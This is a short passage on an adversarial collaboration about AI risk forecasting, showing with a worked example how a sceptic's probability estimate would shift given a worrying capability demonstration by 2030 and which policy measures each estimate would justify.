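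The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration generally said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory would. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better test questions were with a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks a worrying result by 2030 has a 20% chance. That result would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 3.4%, enough to justify the six-month delay. Without it, the estimate would fall to about 0.4%, which justifies the three cheapest measures but not the delay.
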